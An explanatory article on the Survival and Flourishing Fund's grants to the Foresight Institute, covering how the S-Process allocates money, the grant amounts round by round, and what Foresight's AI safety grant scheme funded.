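# Survival and Flourishing Fund grants to the Foresight Institute

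## The fund, the institute and how a grant is decided

The Foresight Institute is a non-profit organisation in San Francisco that supports research on emerging technologies and on making them safe. K. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded it in 1986 to prepare for nanotechnology, the building of materials and machines at the scale of single molecules. It still works on nanotechnology and has added secure AI, neurotechnology, longevity, space and a programme called Existential Hope, which describes and promotes good long-term futures. Allison Duettmann is its president and chief executive. The institute also regrants, passing on donated money as grants to others, including through a scheme for AI safety research.

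The Foresight Institute has received some of its own funding through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which has recommended several small grants to the institute and, in 2021, a larger one that passed through it to another organisation. SFF describes itself as a website that organises materials for donations, and it publishes recommendations but does not distribute grants. The money comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and founding engineer of Skype who gives chiefly to work on preventing human extinction. SFF uses the term "Funder" for a donor whose money is given out in a round. Tallinn was the only Funder in 2024 and 2025, but some earlier rounds had more. SFF's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) also lists the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and The Casey and Family Foundation.

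The sums have grown a great deal since the first round. The yearly figures below add up the round totals in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, except the 2025 figure, which comes from the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

| Year | Rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | One, in the fourth quarter | $2.0 million |
| 2020 | Two | $5.4 million |
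| 2021 | Two | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | Two | $18.1 million |
| 2023 | Two, plus $9.6 million organised by Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme | $42.3 million |
| 2024 | One, plus a $4.1 million round for safety mechanisms in computer hardware | $24.0 million |
| 2025 | One | $34.9 million |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million for 2026 across a main round and three themed rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

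### The S-Process

SFF chooses grants through the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". The Funder delegates the judging to a panel of Recommenders, and software calculates where the money would go if each of them had a share of it to spend. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) outlines the mechanism. Zvi Mowshowitz, who served as a Recommender in 2021 and 2024, provides much of the detail in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (Zvi, 2024).

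Recommenders first read the applications and interview some of the applicants. Each Recommender then gives every applicant a marginal value function, a curve showing how much the next dollar would be worth given what the applicant has received so far. A charity usually spends its first dollars on its most useful work, so the curve falls as the grant grows. The Funder draws similar curves for the Recommenders to show how much he wants to defer to each one, and these curves determine how much of the money each Recommender directs.

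The algorithm then simulates the Recommenders taking turns to allocate $1,000 at a time. Each $1,000 goes to the applicant that ranks highest on that Recommender's curves, counting what the applicant has already received from the others. This continues until every Recommender's share has run out. The Recommenders look at the resulting table, vote on which disagreements to discuss, and revise their curves, and the software runs again. In 2024 they had three or four three-hour meetings. Their inputs become final at the end of the last meeting, but the Funder can still adjust the amounts afterwards.

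This invented example shows the effect of taking turns. Two Recommenders, Ana and Ben, each have $30,000 to allocate in steps of $10,000. Three charities, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have applied. The numbers are the value each Recommender places on each successive $10,000 for a charity.

| Invented values | First $10,000 | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana on Alder | 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
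| Ana on Birch | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Ana on Cedar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben on Alder | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben on Birch | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben on Cedar | 8 | 7 | 6 | 2 |

Ana goes first and gives to Alder, which she values at 10. Ben gives to Cedar, which he values at 8. In the second round, Ana gives to Alder again because she values a second step there at 8 and a first step for Birch at 7. Ben gives to Cedar again because he values a second step there at 7 and a first step for Birch at 5. In the third round, Ana values another step for Alder at only 6, so she gives to Birch. Ben gives to Cedar again, where he values a third step at 6. Alder receives $20,000, Birch $10,000 and Cedar $30,000, so the largest grant goes to a charity that Ana considers worthless.

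If the software had instead averaged the two sets of values and spent the same $60,000 on the highest averages, Alder would have received $40,000, Birch $20,000 and Cedar nothing. Cedar would have missed out because its first step averages only 4 and six other steps score higher. Under the turn-taking rule, Ana cannot veto Cedar, but she can try to persuade Ben not to fund it, and the Funder can give Ben less to spend.

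SFF intends this. It says in its announcements that the system generally favours funding things that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund", and warns that the results do not represent the group's average opinion. Zvi says an applicant needs a champion. A grant to the Foresight Institute is therefore good evidence that somebody on the panel rated it highly at the margin, but weak evidence of what the others thought.

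The size of a grant is also hard to interpret. Mowshowitz put a low value on large grants to organisations that he expected to raise money easily elsewhere, but he still wanted to give them a little as an endorsement. The software also changed between his two rounds. In 2021 a Recommender could set only the value of the first dollar, the point at which more money became useless, and the bend of the curve between them, which tended to favour applicants who asked for a lot. By 2024 Recommenders could draw the curve in straight segments, so they could rate the first $100,000 very highly and anything beyond it at almost nothing. A small grant can therefore come from a Recommender who strongly supports the applicant but thinks a small sum is enough, or from one who is only mildly interested.

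The grant figures do not rest on thorough audits. Mowshowitz had well over 100 applications to judge and roughly $1 million to allocate. He read most applications once, and his calls with the applicants he looked at closely mostly lasted 30 to 60 minutes. He was most confident when someone he trusted worked on a project or vouched for it, or when he could verify an accomplishment himself, and he conceded that this favours insiders. Foresight probably benefits, since it has four decades of history and many contacts in this field.

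In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Oliver Habryka, who built the S-Process, calls SFF's management risk averse and opinionated about which grants it allows. If he is right, a champion on the panel may not always be enough to win a grant. Tallinn, the Funder, can also give money without the panel. In 2023 he gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before the round finished, and the S-Process then arrived at $223,000 for the same group.

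The curves extend beyond the money available, so SFF can also rerun a finished round with a larger budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) does this for the benefit of other donors. Foresight would have received $50,000 more if the 2025 budget had been $5 million larger, and $70,000 more if it had been $15 million larger. This $20,000 difference suggests that the Recommenders saw fairly little use for much more money there, at least compared with the alternatives.

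### Speculation Grants

A round takes six to eight months from announcement to recommendations. SFF introduced Speculation Grants in 2022 for applicants who need money sooner. According to SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, the program began with about 20 volunteers, who had roughly $4 million between them. By February 2025 there were about 40, now called Speculators, with about $20 million. Any one of them can approve a grant alone, in principle within a week of the request.

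The early grant is deducted from whatever the applicant later wins in the round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* gives the further payment as max(0, Z − Y), where Y is the Speculation Grant and Z is the amount the round recommends. An applicant with an early grant of $50,000 receives $30,000 more if the round recommends $80,000, but keeps the $50,000 and receives nothing further if it recommends $20,000. The total is therefore the larger of the two amounts. SFF's tables show the Speculation Grant in brackets with the round's recommendation, and adding the two together counts some of the money twice.

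After the round, SFF adjusts each Speculator's budget according to how highly the Recommenders valued the grants that Speculator approved. In SFF's example, a Speculator named Alice starts with $200,000 and approves a $50,000 grant. By the Recommenders' curves, that grant is worth $33,000, measured against the best dollar in the round. Tallinn has chosen to replenish budgets at three times this value, so Alice gets $99,000 back and now has $249,000 to recommend, none of which goes to her personally. This encourages Speculators to anticipate what the Recommenders will value, though they are free to use their budgets on grants the Recommenders are unlikely to value.

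Since 2024, an application has also normally needed a Speculation Grant to enter a round. Mowshowitz says the threshold that year was $10,000. A Recommender can still bring in an application without one, but this is rare. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says over 95% of the applications it evaluated had a Speculation Grant. That figure covers only applications that reached the panel, so it can't be used to work out how many applicants Speculators turned away.

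### Tracks

Each round had a single panel until 2024, when SFF divided the Recommenders into three tracks, with six on the Main Track, three on the Freedom Track and three on the Fairness Track. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) explains that SFF made this change because certain values are now championed mainly by the left or mainly by the right, and a process that looks for bipartisan agreement can neglect them even when everyone would benefit. The Freedom Track sought work on free speech, on individual liberties such as privacy and property, and on the self-government of separate territories. The Fairness Track sought work on monopoly in AI, on unfair discrimination, and on giving the global majority more say over AI and more of its benefits.

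Applicants can flag their proposal for either specialised track, but all three tracks consider every eligible application. An applicant's total is the sum of the tracks' recommendations plus a contribution from a simulated participant, the Synthetic Mean Recommender. As in the example above, the software averages all the Recommenders' curves with equal weight, then uses the result to direct some of the money. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the Synthetic Mean Recommender accounted for $1.69 million of the $19.01 million recommended that year, about 9%. Its share was about 10% in 2025, and the rest still depended on individual Recommenders championing an applicant.

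The name of a track is a poor guide to why its members backed an application. Mowshowitz sat on the Freedom Track in 2024 and asked at the first session how much to emphasise freedom. The answer was to give it some emphasis, but not to the exclusion of other factors, and he found few applications with a strong freedom argument. In 2025 the Freedom Track's Recommenders directed $13.99 million, compared with an estimate of $2 million to $4 million. Applications aimed at freedom alone received $1.11 million, and those aimed at both values received $10.71 million. SFF said that Recommenders had crossed track boundaries so much that the distinctions meant less.

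This matters for Foresight because the Freedom Track supplied most of what SFF recommended for it in both years. Those figures show which panel wanted to fund the institute, but not whether anyone saw it as a freedom project. In 2024 SFF also kept the three Freedom Recommenders apart from the other nine, so one who strongly favored a grant had only two colleagues to persuade or be dissuaded by.

### Reading a published recommendation

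Each entry in SFF's tables lists a purpose and a receiving charity. For Foresight the purpose is usually "general support", so the institute may spend the money on any of its work, including salaries, events, rent and regranting. Outsiders cannot tell which programmes a general-support grant funded unless the recipient reports it.

The receiving charity is the registered body that takes the payment. SFF can recommend grants to non-profits and, in a few countries, to companies. An unregistered project or lone researcher needs a fiscal sponsor, a charity that accepts and administers the money on their behalf. Ashgro, Inc. does this for AI Safety Camp, a training programme for new researchers. Foresight is a charity and receives its own grants directly. It can also receive a grant on someone else's behalf, as it did in 2021, in which case it keeps only any fee it charges.

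The Survival and Flourishing Fund warns that some published recommendations may never become grants, if Tallinn finds them too difficult or slow to complete, and that details such as the purpose or the fiscal sponsor may change afterwards. In 2025, $9.7 million of the $34.3 million recommended was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only as the recipient raises money from other donors. Foresight's recommendation that year did not include a matching pledge.

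A charity typically receives the money within about 20 business days of approval, though checks by the donor-advised fund that handles it (a charitable account from which a donor recommends gifts) can add one to three months. Little information becomes public even after the grant is paid. The organization that makes the payment may ask for reports, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund does not, and it says it generally doesn't track what grantees do after a grant.

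## The grants round by round

SFF has recommended three grants for the Foresight Institute's own general support, in 2022, 2024 and 2025. In 2021 it also recommended $485,000 for the AI Objectives Institute, with Foresight as the receiving charity. Tallinn was the Funder for all four. The amounts below come from SFF's announcement of each round, and the round totals for 2021 and 2022 come from its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The last column shows each recommendation as a share of its round's total.

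| Round | Grant for | Recommended | Speculation Grant | Payment due | Round total | Share of round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2021 | AI Objectives Institute, through Foresight | $485,000 | None | $485,000 | $9.61 million | 5.0% |
| First half of 2022 | Foresight | $15,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 | $8.06 million | 0.2% |
| 2024 | Foresight | $51,000 | $10,000 | $51,000 | $19.01 million | 0.27% |
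| 2025 | Foresight | $175,000 | $30,000 | $175,000 | $34.33 million | 0.51% |
| **Foresight's own grants** | | **$241,000** | **$120,000** | **$306,000** | | |

The payments due exceed the recommendations by $65,000, all of it from 2022, the only year in which the Speculation Grant was larger than the recommendation. Speculators approved $120,000 of the $306,000 before any panel had finished, and the other $186,000 came after the rounds.

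The grants from 2022 to 2025 total $306,000, an average of $76,500 a year. That is probably less than the full cost of one experienced employee in San Francisco. SFF's tables don't include the institute's total income, so they don't show what share of it came from these grants.

### The 2021 payment for the AI Objectives Institute

In its second round of 2021, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $485,000 for general support of the AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit AI research group that the computer scientist Peter Eckersley had co-founded that year. The fund does not explain why the money went through Foresight, but it was probably because the group did not yet have its own charity status.

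SFF kept funding the group after it stopped using Foresight as its receiving charity. SFF's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists $492,000 for the group, including a $140,000 Speculation Grant, with The Goodly Institute as the receiving charity. In 2024 SFF recommended another $538,000, with the group as its own receiving charity. The three recommendations total $1.515 million, of which Foresight handled just under a third.

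The payments to Foresight in SFF's tables add up to $791,000, but 61% of that belonged to the AI Objectives Institute.

The 2021 recommendation is also very weak evidence of what the panel thought of Foresight, since the Recommenders were judging a different organisation, the AI Objectives Institute. In 2024, both organisations received recommendations, but from entirely different sources. The Fairness Track recommended $419,000 for the AI Objectives Institute and the Synthetic Mean Recommender added $119,000, while the Main and Freedom Tracks supported Foresight.

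### The 2022 Speculation Grant

Foresight's first grant of its own came from a round with five Recommenders, who recommended $15,000. Only five of the 32 recipients received smaller recommendations, four of them for $5,000 each. If the software was already allocating money in steps of $1,000, about 15 of more than 8,000 steps went to Foresight, before any adjustment by Tallinn.

Foresight kept the $80,000 Speculation Grant it already had and received nothing further. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) lists early grants for nine of the 32 recipients. The panel recommended more than the early grant for four of them and less for the other five. Foresight's early grant exceeded the panel's recommendation by $65,000, the largest difference among the five. The next largest was $25,000.

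So about four-fifths of this payment depended on one or more Speculators who valued Foresight much more highly than the panel did. The scheme was new that year, so Speculators had no earlier rounds to show them what a panel would support. The grant is decent evidence that Foresight had a keen supporter somewhere in SFF's network, but poor evidence that the 2022 panel thought $80,000 was the right amount.

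### The 2024 and 2025 recommendations

In the 2024 round, SFF recommended $51,000 for Foresight, with $16,000 from the Main Track and $35,000 from the Freedom Track. Foresight had already received $10,000 through a Speculation Grant, the usual minimum for entering the round. The round's table has 80 entries averaging about $238,000, and only 13 are smaller than Foresight's.

In 2025 the recommendation rose to $175,000, with $33,000 from the Main Track and $142,000 from the Freedom Track. After the $30,000 Speculation Grant, $145,000 remained to be paid. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts 89 recommended organisations, which makes the average recommendation about $386,000. Foresight's was still well below that, but it was now larger than 35 other entries.

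This looks like a large rise in the panel's opinion of Foresight. The track totals suggest a duller explanation for most of it.

| Source of recommendation | Total, 2024 | To Foresight | Share | Total, 2025 | To Foresight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $11.78 million | $16,000 | 0.14% | $14.97 million | $33,000 | 0.22% |
| Freedom Track | $3.29 million | $35,000 | 1.06% | $13.99 million | $142,000 | 1.02% |
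| Fairness Track | $2.26 million | $0 | 0% | $1.80 million | $0 | 0% |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | $1.69 million | $0 | 0% | $3.58 million | $0 | 0% |

The Freedom Track gave Foresight about 1% of its money in both years. The track directed more than four times as much money in 2025, and Foresight's amount rose almost in proportion. That rise accounts for $107,000 of the $124,000 increase in Foresight's total. If the track had directed only $3.29 million again and Foresight had kept the same share, Foresight would have received about $33,000 from the track and about $66,000 in total.

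That calculation is rough, because a Recommender with less money spends it on favourites first, so Foresight's share might have gone up or down. Still, the grant's size seems to have depended heavily on how much Tallinn chose to defer to the Freedom Recommenders. The Main Track's share rose from 0.14% to 0.22%, but the amounts are so small that a modest change in one person's curve could explain the increase.

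Other applicants' recommendations changed much more from year to year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety organisation in Berkeley, received a recommendation of $54,000 in 2024, only $3,000 more than Foresight. In 2025 its recommendation was $1,607,000, nearly all of it from the Freedom Track and most of it as a matching pledge. SFF's algorithm boosted applicants that accepted such a pledge, to account for the outside money they would have to raise. Foresight had no pledge, so it presumably got no boost.

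The Freedom Track's steady 1% may also reflect its membership. Zvi Mowshowitz and Nell Watson sat on it in both years, and the third member was anonymous each time. The named Main Track Recommenders all changed, from Scott Alexander, Benjamin Todd and Deger Turan in 2024 to Malo Bourgon, Nate Soares, Nathan Labenz and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in 2025. The Main Track's smaller contributions may have come from different people, but this can't be confirmed because some members were anonymous.

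The Synthetic Mean Recommender gave Foresight nothing in either year, because another dollar to Foresight did not rank high enough on the average of the panel's curves. This is consistent with a few panel members supporting Foresight while many others preferred other uses of the money. It isn't a strong mark against Foresight, since the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also received nothing from this source in 2025.

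### What the Recommenders have disclosed

SFF's tables don't include reasons for individual amounts, and they list recommendations by track, not by person. Mowshowitz's curves could therefore account for all or none of the Freedom Track's $177,000 over the two years. SFF lets Recommenders publish their own inputs if they protect anonymous colleagues and applicants' privacy.

A Recommender who objects to a recommendation can publicly disendorse it, and SFF then marks the entry in its tables with an asterisk. The Charter Cities Institute had two asterisks in 2024, and Ovelle Bio had two in 2025. Foresight had none in any of its three rounds. No Recommenders in those rounds objected strongly enough to disendorse its grants publicly, although they may have seen little reason to do so with grants this small.

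Mowshowitz recalls in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that he struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, found an abundance in 2024 and saw even more good ones in 2025. Many of the 2025 applicants were growing beyond what the Recommenders could support. Grants were therefore probably harder to win in the later rounds, and a small grant in those rounds may reflect strong competing applications as much as doubts about Foresight.

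### What Foresight would have received from a larger budget

SFF's 2025 list of further funding opportunities has an entry paid to The Foresight Institute, almost certainly for the institute's own work. The list is alphabetical by applicant, and this entry falls between the Flourishing Future Foundation and Forethought Research, where Foresight's name belongs. The institute also did not receive money on behalf of any other applicant in that year's main table.

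Foresight's total would have risen to $225,000 if the round had been $5 million larger, and to $245,000 if it had been $15 million larger. The institute would have received 1% of the first extra $5 million but only 0.2% of the next $10 million. Part of that drop may come from how the Survival and Flourishing Fund divided the extra money among the Recommenders. It used Tallinn's existing curves for the first $5 million, but these did not extend any further, so it divided the remaining $10 million in fixed proportions.

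The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) has a similar entry, again identifiable as Foresight's by its alphabetical position. It shows no extra money for Foresight if the round had another $5 million to distribute, and an extra $60,000 if it had another $10 million. The $60,000 would have more than doubled Foresight's grant that year. The recommendation at $5 million may have been above zero but too small to publish, since SFF published only further recommendations of at least $100,000 or at least 10% of the applicant's base request.

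SFF does not publish how much Foresight asked for, but this rule helps put an upper limit on it. Foresight's further amounts were all below $100,000, so they must have qualified under the 10% test. If SFF applied that test to the additional amount, as the rule's wording suggests, then Foresight's base request was no more than $600,000 in 2024 and $700,000 in 2025. The round would then have met at least 8.5% of the request in 2024 and at least 25% in 2025, and the true percentages could be much higher.

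### Rounds without a grant to Foresight

SFF ran twelve S-Process rounds between 2019 and 2025, including a 2024 round for safety mechanisms in computer hardware. Foresight does not appear in the recommendations for the last quarter of 2019, the second half of 2020, the first half of 2021, the second half of 2022 or either half of 2023. It is also absent from the hardware round's results, *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024). That round supported specialised engineering, so there is no particular reason to expect Foresight on its list.

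The totals above do not cover the first half of 2020, when SFF distributed $1.82 million. Any grant to Foresight in that round would increase them.

Foresight's absence from a list does not show whether a panel turned it down or it never applied, because SFF does not publish the names of unsuccessful applicants. Its absence also does not completely rule out a payment. Until the first half of 2021, any single Recommender could veto the group's public endorsement of a grant, and the Funder could still make the grant without it appearing in the round's table. Later tables show Speculation Grants only for applicants that the panel went on to recommend, so they would omit an early grant to Foresight if the panel then gave it nothing.

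Since 2024, SFF has also made grants through its Initiative Committee, which chooses them without asking for applications. These grants are not included in the S-Process tables. For these reasons, $306,000 is best treated as the documented minimum from the rounds covered here.

The figures also stop at 2025. SFF expected to announce the main 2026 recommendations in September and those of its three themed rounds by the end of November. The themed round on human self-enhancement, estimated at $2 million to $4 million, overlaps with Foresight's work on neurotechnology and longevity. An organisation can apply to more than one round, but each application must be for a distinct project with its own team and budget.

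For the main round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund again estimated that the Freedom Track would direct $2 million to $4 million. A 1% share would give Foresight $20,000 to $40,000 from the track, far less than in 2025, though the track far exceeded the same estimate that year.

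## Foresight's AI safety grants and what they paid for

The Foresight Institute opened its AI safety grant scheme in August 2023. According to the institute's *Audited Financial Statements 2024* (2026), the scheme cost $1.52 million in 2024, about 40% of the institute's spending that year. SFF's general-support grants could in principle have paid for some of this, so how much credit SFF deserves, if any, depends on who else funded the scheme and what the recipients produced.

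### How the scheme grew

In its opening announcement, the Foresight Institute offered $1 million to $1.2 million a year for three areas of AI safety that it thought might be under-explored:

- Neurotechnology, including brain-computer interfaces (devices that connect a brain to a computer) and whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a brain's processes in software. Foresight also wanted cheaper "lo-fi" versions, in which a model learns to imitate a person or animal from data such as a lifetime of video, with no brain scan.
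- Computer security and cryptography, both to protect AI systems and to help organisations that build AI check on one another without exposing private data.
- Safe multipolar scenarios, meaning futures with many powerful AI systems or actors and no single dominant one. Projects here use game theory and simulations to look for ways to prevent collusion and encourage cooperation.

The Foresight Institute (2024) added a fourth area, automated research and forecasting, in November 2024. The planned budget rose sharply in its *Request for Proposals* (2025) and fell in 2026.

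| Date | Areas | Planned total per year | Usual size of grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Three | $1 million to $1.2 million | Not stated |
| November 2024 | Four | $1.5 million to $2 million | Not stated |
| January 2025 | Four | $4.5 million to $5.5 million | $10,000 to over $300,000 |
| First half of 2026 | Seven | About $3 million | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| October 2026 | Three broad calls | Not stated | $30,000 to $100,000 |

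These are plans, but the $1.5 million in AI safety grants that the Foresight Institute (2024) reported for 2024 fits that year's plan well. The 2025 budget was much more ambitious. Foresight entered 2025 with $1.42 million restricted to AI safety and another $2.03 million in an endowment for brain emulation, so it needed new donations to reach even $4.5 million.

Foresight's seven areas in early 2026 included longevity and molecular nanotechnology, to which it did not apply its AI safety criteria. It therefore planned to spend less than $3 million on AI safety.

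### The Manifund appeal

The scheme ran short of money early on. In an appeal on Manifund, a website where projects ask for charitable donations, the Foresight Institute said it had given $440,000 to ten projects since the launch, though it thought they could have made good use of $2.4 million. It could not afford to fund another 12 applications that it considered worth supporting, which had asked for between $890,000 and $3.1 million in total.

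Foresight asked for $1 million and said it would spend 80% on grants and 20% on running the scheme. The full amount would have added $800,000 for grants, less than the lowest total the 12 applicants wanted.

The appeal is good evidence that Foresight wanted to fund more applicants than it could afford, but weaker evidence that the projects were good, because Foresight had chosen them itself and did not name the 12. The shortage seems to have eased by the end of 2024, given the $1.42 million Foresight still had, though it may already have promised some of that to grantees it pays in stages.

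### The AI Nodes and the current terms

Foresight now ties its grants to AI Nodes, which are shared workspaces with computing power and a programme of events. Foresight's *We are launching new AI Nodes in San Francisco & Berlin* (2025) announced the first two. Foresight has since set up a community node in Cape Town with the Cape Institute for Safe AI. People without a grant can also apply for free workspace and computing power, according to Foresight's *AI for Safety and Science Nodes in Berlin and the Bay Area*.

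The latest call for proposals, in the Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, closed on 31 October 2026. Reviews take about three months, so applicants should hear around the end of January 2027. The call had three parts:

- local compute, meaning computers that individuals or communities own and control
- coordination and accountability, which includes AI insurance and independent assessment of AI risks
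- science that relies heavily on AI, which includes nanotechnology, brain emulation and some longevity research

Brain emulation has survived every revision of the scheme. Computer security, one of the original areas, no longer has a call of its own.

Foresight strongly prefers applicants who will work at a node, at least for short periods, which could change who gets the money. Siviq's *The Foresight Institute*, a transcription of the institute's 2024 tax filing, lists $596,000 in foreign grants, about 41% of the total. Past grantees include Florian Tramèr in Zurich and Gernot Heiser in Sydney. Researchers like them would now have to travel to be strong candidates.

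Staff check each proposal for fit and quality, then send the strong ones to technical advisors. Some applicants also get written questions or a short call. The stated process was more demanding in January 2025, when Foresight promised that at least three advisors would review every proposal that passed the first check and that each of those applicants would have a 15-minute interview. By May, the Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025) gave no number of advisors and made the interview optional.

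The criteria favour projects that could reduce existential risk from AI and reach concrete milestones within one to three years. Foresight is willing to back speculative work if the potential benefit is large. It now also prioritises projects that use AI instead of large teams to do the work.

Overheads can't exceed 10% of direct research costs, which is far less than many universities normally charge. Grantees must submit a budget and regular progress updates. They must also make their code, data and other outputs open source, which was only a preference in an earlier 2026 version of the Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*.

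### Who pays for the grants

Foresight did not name a donor when it opened the scheme, writing only that it "has received funding". On Manifund it mentioned a recurring donation of about $1 million a year, dedicated to these grants, again without naming the donor. That sum is close to the whole original budget, so the scheme probably depended almost entirely on this donation at first.

Foresight received a much larger gift in 2024. Its accounts for that year list $4.49 million in cryptocurrency restricted to AI safety and an endowment, and its tax filing shows that nearly all of this, $4,486,088, came as one contribution. The donor is anonymous in both documents. The contribution made up almost half of Foresight's income for the year, which ProPublica's *The Foresight Institute* puts at $9.36 million, up from $3.56 million in 2023.

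Foresight named three funders in early 2026: Protocol Labs, which develops blockchain-based data storage, and two investment firms, Gigafund and 100 Plus Capital. Unnamed private funders also contributed. Protocol Labs' blockchain work is not enough evidence to identify it as the source of the cryptocurrency gift.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, does not appear to be the original donor, although it published a $1 million grant to Foresight in July 2023, a month before the scheme opened. The project summary for that grant, in the Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2023), is about Existential Hope. A second entry, also titled *Foresight Institute* (2023), lists a further $290,000 that October for Existential Hope and a programme called Tech Tree.

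Neither SFF nor Tallinn is among the named funders. Tallinn could be one of the private funders, but there is no evidence that he is. SFF's recorded grants were too small to have been the scheme's main funding. The $80,000 from 2022 would have covered about a month of a $1 million annual budget, if Foresight had not already spent it. The $51,000 recommended in 2024 was about 3% of the scheme's cost that year.

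Foresight also finished 2024 with unspent AI safety money, so it had little reason to put general-support money into the grants. SFF's money more likely went to salaries, events and other costs that donors seldom want to pay for directly. Some of those salaries go to the people who run the grant program, so SFF may have helped it indirectly.

SFF's funding could matter more from now on. Its 2026 recommendations include $769,000 for Foresight from Tallinn, plus a matching pledge of up to $293,000, and $51,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Even without the matching pledge, this is more than two and a half times the $306,000 from all earlier rounds combined, and far more than Foresight's previous share of the Freedom Track would have suggested. The money is again for general support, and it came too late to have paid for the projects below.

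### What the grantees did

Foresight's public list of grantees gives names and affiliations but no amounts. The 2024 tax filing lists amounts for nine research grants to American organisations, but not the scheme they came from. Foresight's grants of every kind came to $1.47 million that year, very close to the cost of the AI safety scheme, so nearly all of these nine probably belong to it. The last column below shows inferred matches between these grants and names on Foresight's list.

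| Recipient in 2024 | Amount | Probable grantee |
|---|---|---|
| Empiriqal | $145,419 | Unclear |
| FAR AI | $107,110 | Adam Gleave |
| University of Pennsylvania | $100,000 | Eva Dyer or Konrad Kording |
| Midfield Security | $90,000 | Unclear |
| Convergence Analysis | $77,116 | Jonas Emanuel Müller |
| MATS Research | $70,000 | MATS Research |
| Ashgro | $59,200 | Unclear, since Ashgro is a fiscal sponsor |
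| Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies | $50,000 | Leonardo Christov-Moore |
| Neurotrust | $50,000 | PK Douglas |

The clearest result, which isn't in the table, comes from neurotechnology. In November 2025 Foresight announced *The State of Brain Emulation*, a report by Niccolò Zanichelli, Maximilian Schons, Isaak Freeman, Philip Shiu and Anton Arkhipov, and said that it had funded the work, without giving the amount. The report addresses how far scientists are from emulating a human brain. Schons also appears on Foresight's list of grantees, affiliated with the company Eon Systems. A report like this can help funders decide whether brain emulation is worth pursuing, but it is not technical progress towards an emulation.

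Müller's project fits best under multipolar scenarios. Foresight said it had supported his work on a web application for Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game used in workshops on how AI might develop, because demand for the workshops was growing. If the $77,116 paid to Convergence Analysis was for this project, it paid for a teaching tool rather than research in the usual sense. Foresight also funded Keenan Pepper's "Embedded Agency Playgrounds", on AI systems that are part of the environment they act in, and promised a preliminary report. Both projects were unfinished when Foresight publicised them.

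FAR AI, a non-profit that does AI safety research, probably received its $107,110 grant from Foresight for security work. Its head, Adam Gleave, spoke at a Foresight evening on AI security in November 2024, but the tax filing gives the purpose only as "research grant". FAR AI also has much larger funders. In its 2025 round, SFF recommended $200,000 for FAR AI, plus up to $719,000 in matching money. Foresight's grant may have made a particular project possible, but a FAR AI paper counts as a result of the grant only if it acknowledges Foresight or clearly describes the work Foresight paid for.

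The $70,000 for MATS Research is even harder to trace. MATS trains new AI safety researchers by pairing them with experienced mentors, so its results are mostly the later work of the people it trains. Foresight's share of the credit for any one result would be tiny.

The forecasting grantees include Benjamin Wilson of Metaculus, a forecasting website, and Adam Binksmith of AI Digest, which explains AI progress to the public. Neither organisation appears in the 2024 filing, possibly because their grants came later, as Foresight only opened this area in November 2024.

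The brain emulation report has the firmest link to the scheme because it is finished and Foresight says it paid for it. For the other projects, the evidence shows a payment or a plan but not a result. Foresight's newsletters also announce scientific papers by its fellows, but those papers did not result from the AI safety grants.

### Are these the right areas?

Foresight argues that many funders already concentrate on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. It prefers to fund neglected approaches that might produce results soon, and by 2025 it was excluding general alignment research.

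The claim of neglect is only partly convincing. SFF's 2026 list includes FAR AI, the Center for AI Safety, Principles of Intelligence and Convergence Analysis, all of which have received Foresight grants or have staff on Foresight's list of grantees. These organisations can raise money elsewhere, although particular projects within them may have struggled to. The claim is stronger for brain emulation, which does not appear in any entry on SFF's list.

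The case for brain emulation depends on whether it arrives early enough to lower the risk from unaligned AI. The Foresight Institute's *Exciting announcement launching our grant for underexplored approaches to AI safety* suggests that greatly accelerating this work could produce aligned software intelligence in time. An emulation might share human values because it is a copy of a human brain. Foresight also thinks emulations might be easier to interpret than other AI systems of similar ability.

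On Manifund, Foresight said the question was whether these technologies "could be sped up enough and be made safe enough", and it invited proposals on why each area might not matter. It said one of the two most likely ways for the scheme to fail was that its chosen areas would have little effect on AI safety even if the projects succeeded.

The more obvious problem is that Foresight expects advanced AI soon and asks grantees for milestones within one to three years, but a full emulation of a human brain looks very unlikely on that schedule. Its plan for a $20 million brain emulation endowment also seems better suited to a long wait.

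The lo-fi approach is Foresight's main answer to this, because training a model on behaviour and brain recordings could be much quicker and cheaper than copying a brain in detail. But it loses much of emulation's appeal, which is that a detailed copy might inherit a person's values. A model trained to imitate someone's behaviour could still act differently in situations its training data did not cover, so it would have much the same alignment problem as other AI systems.

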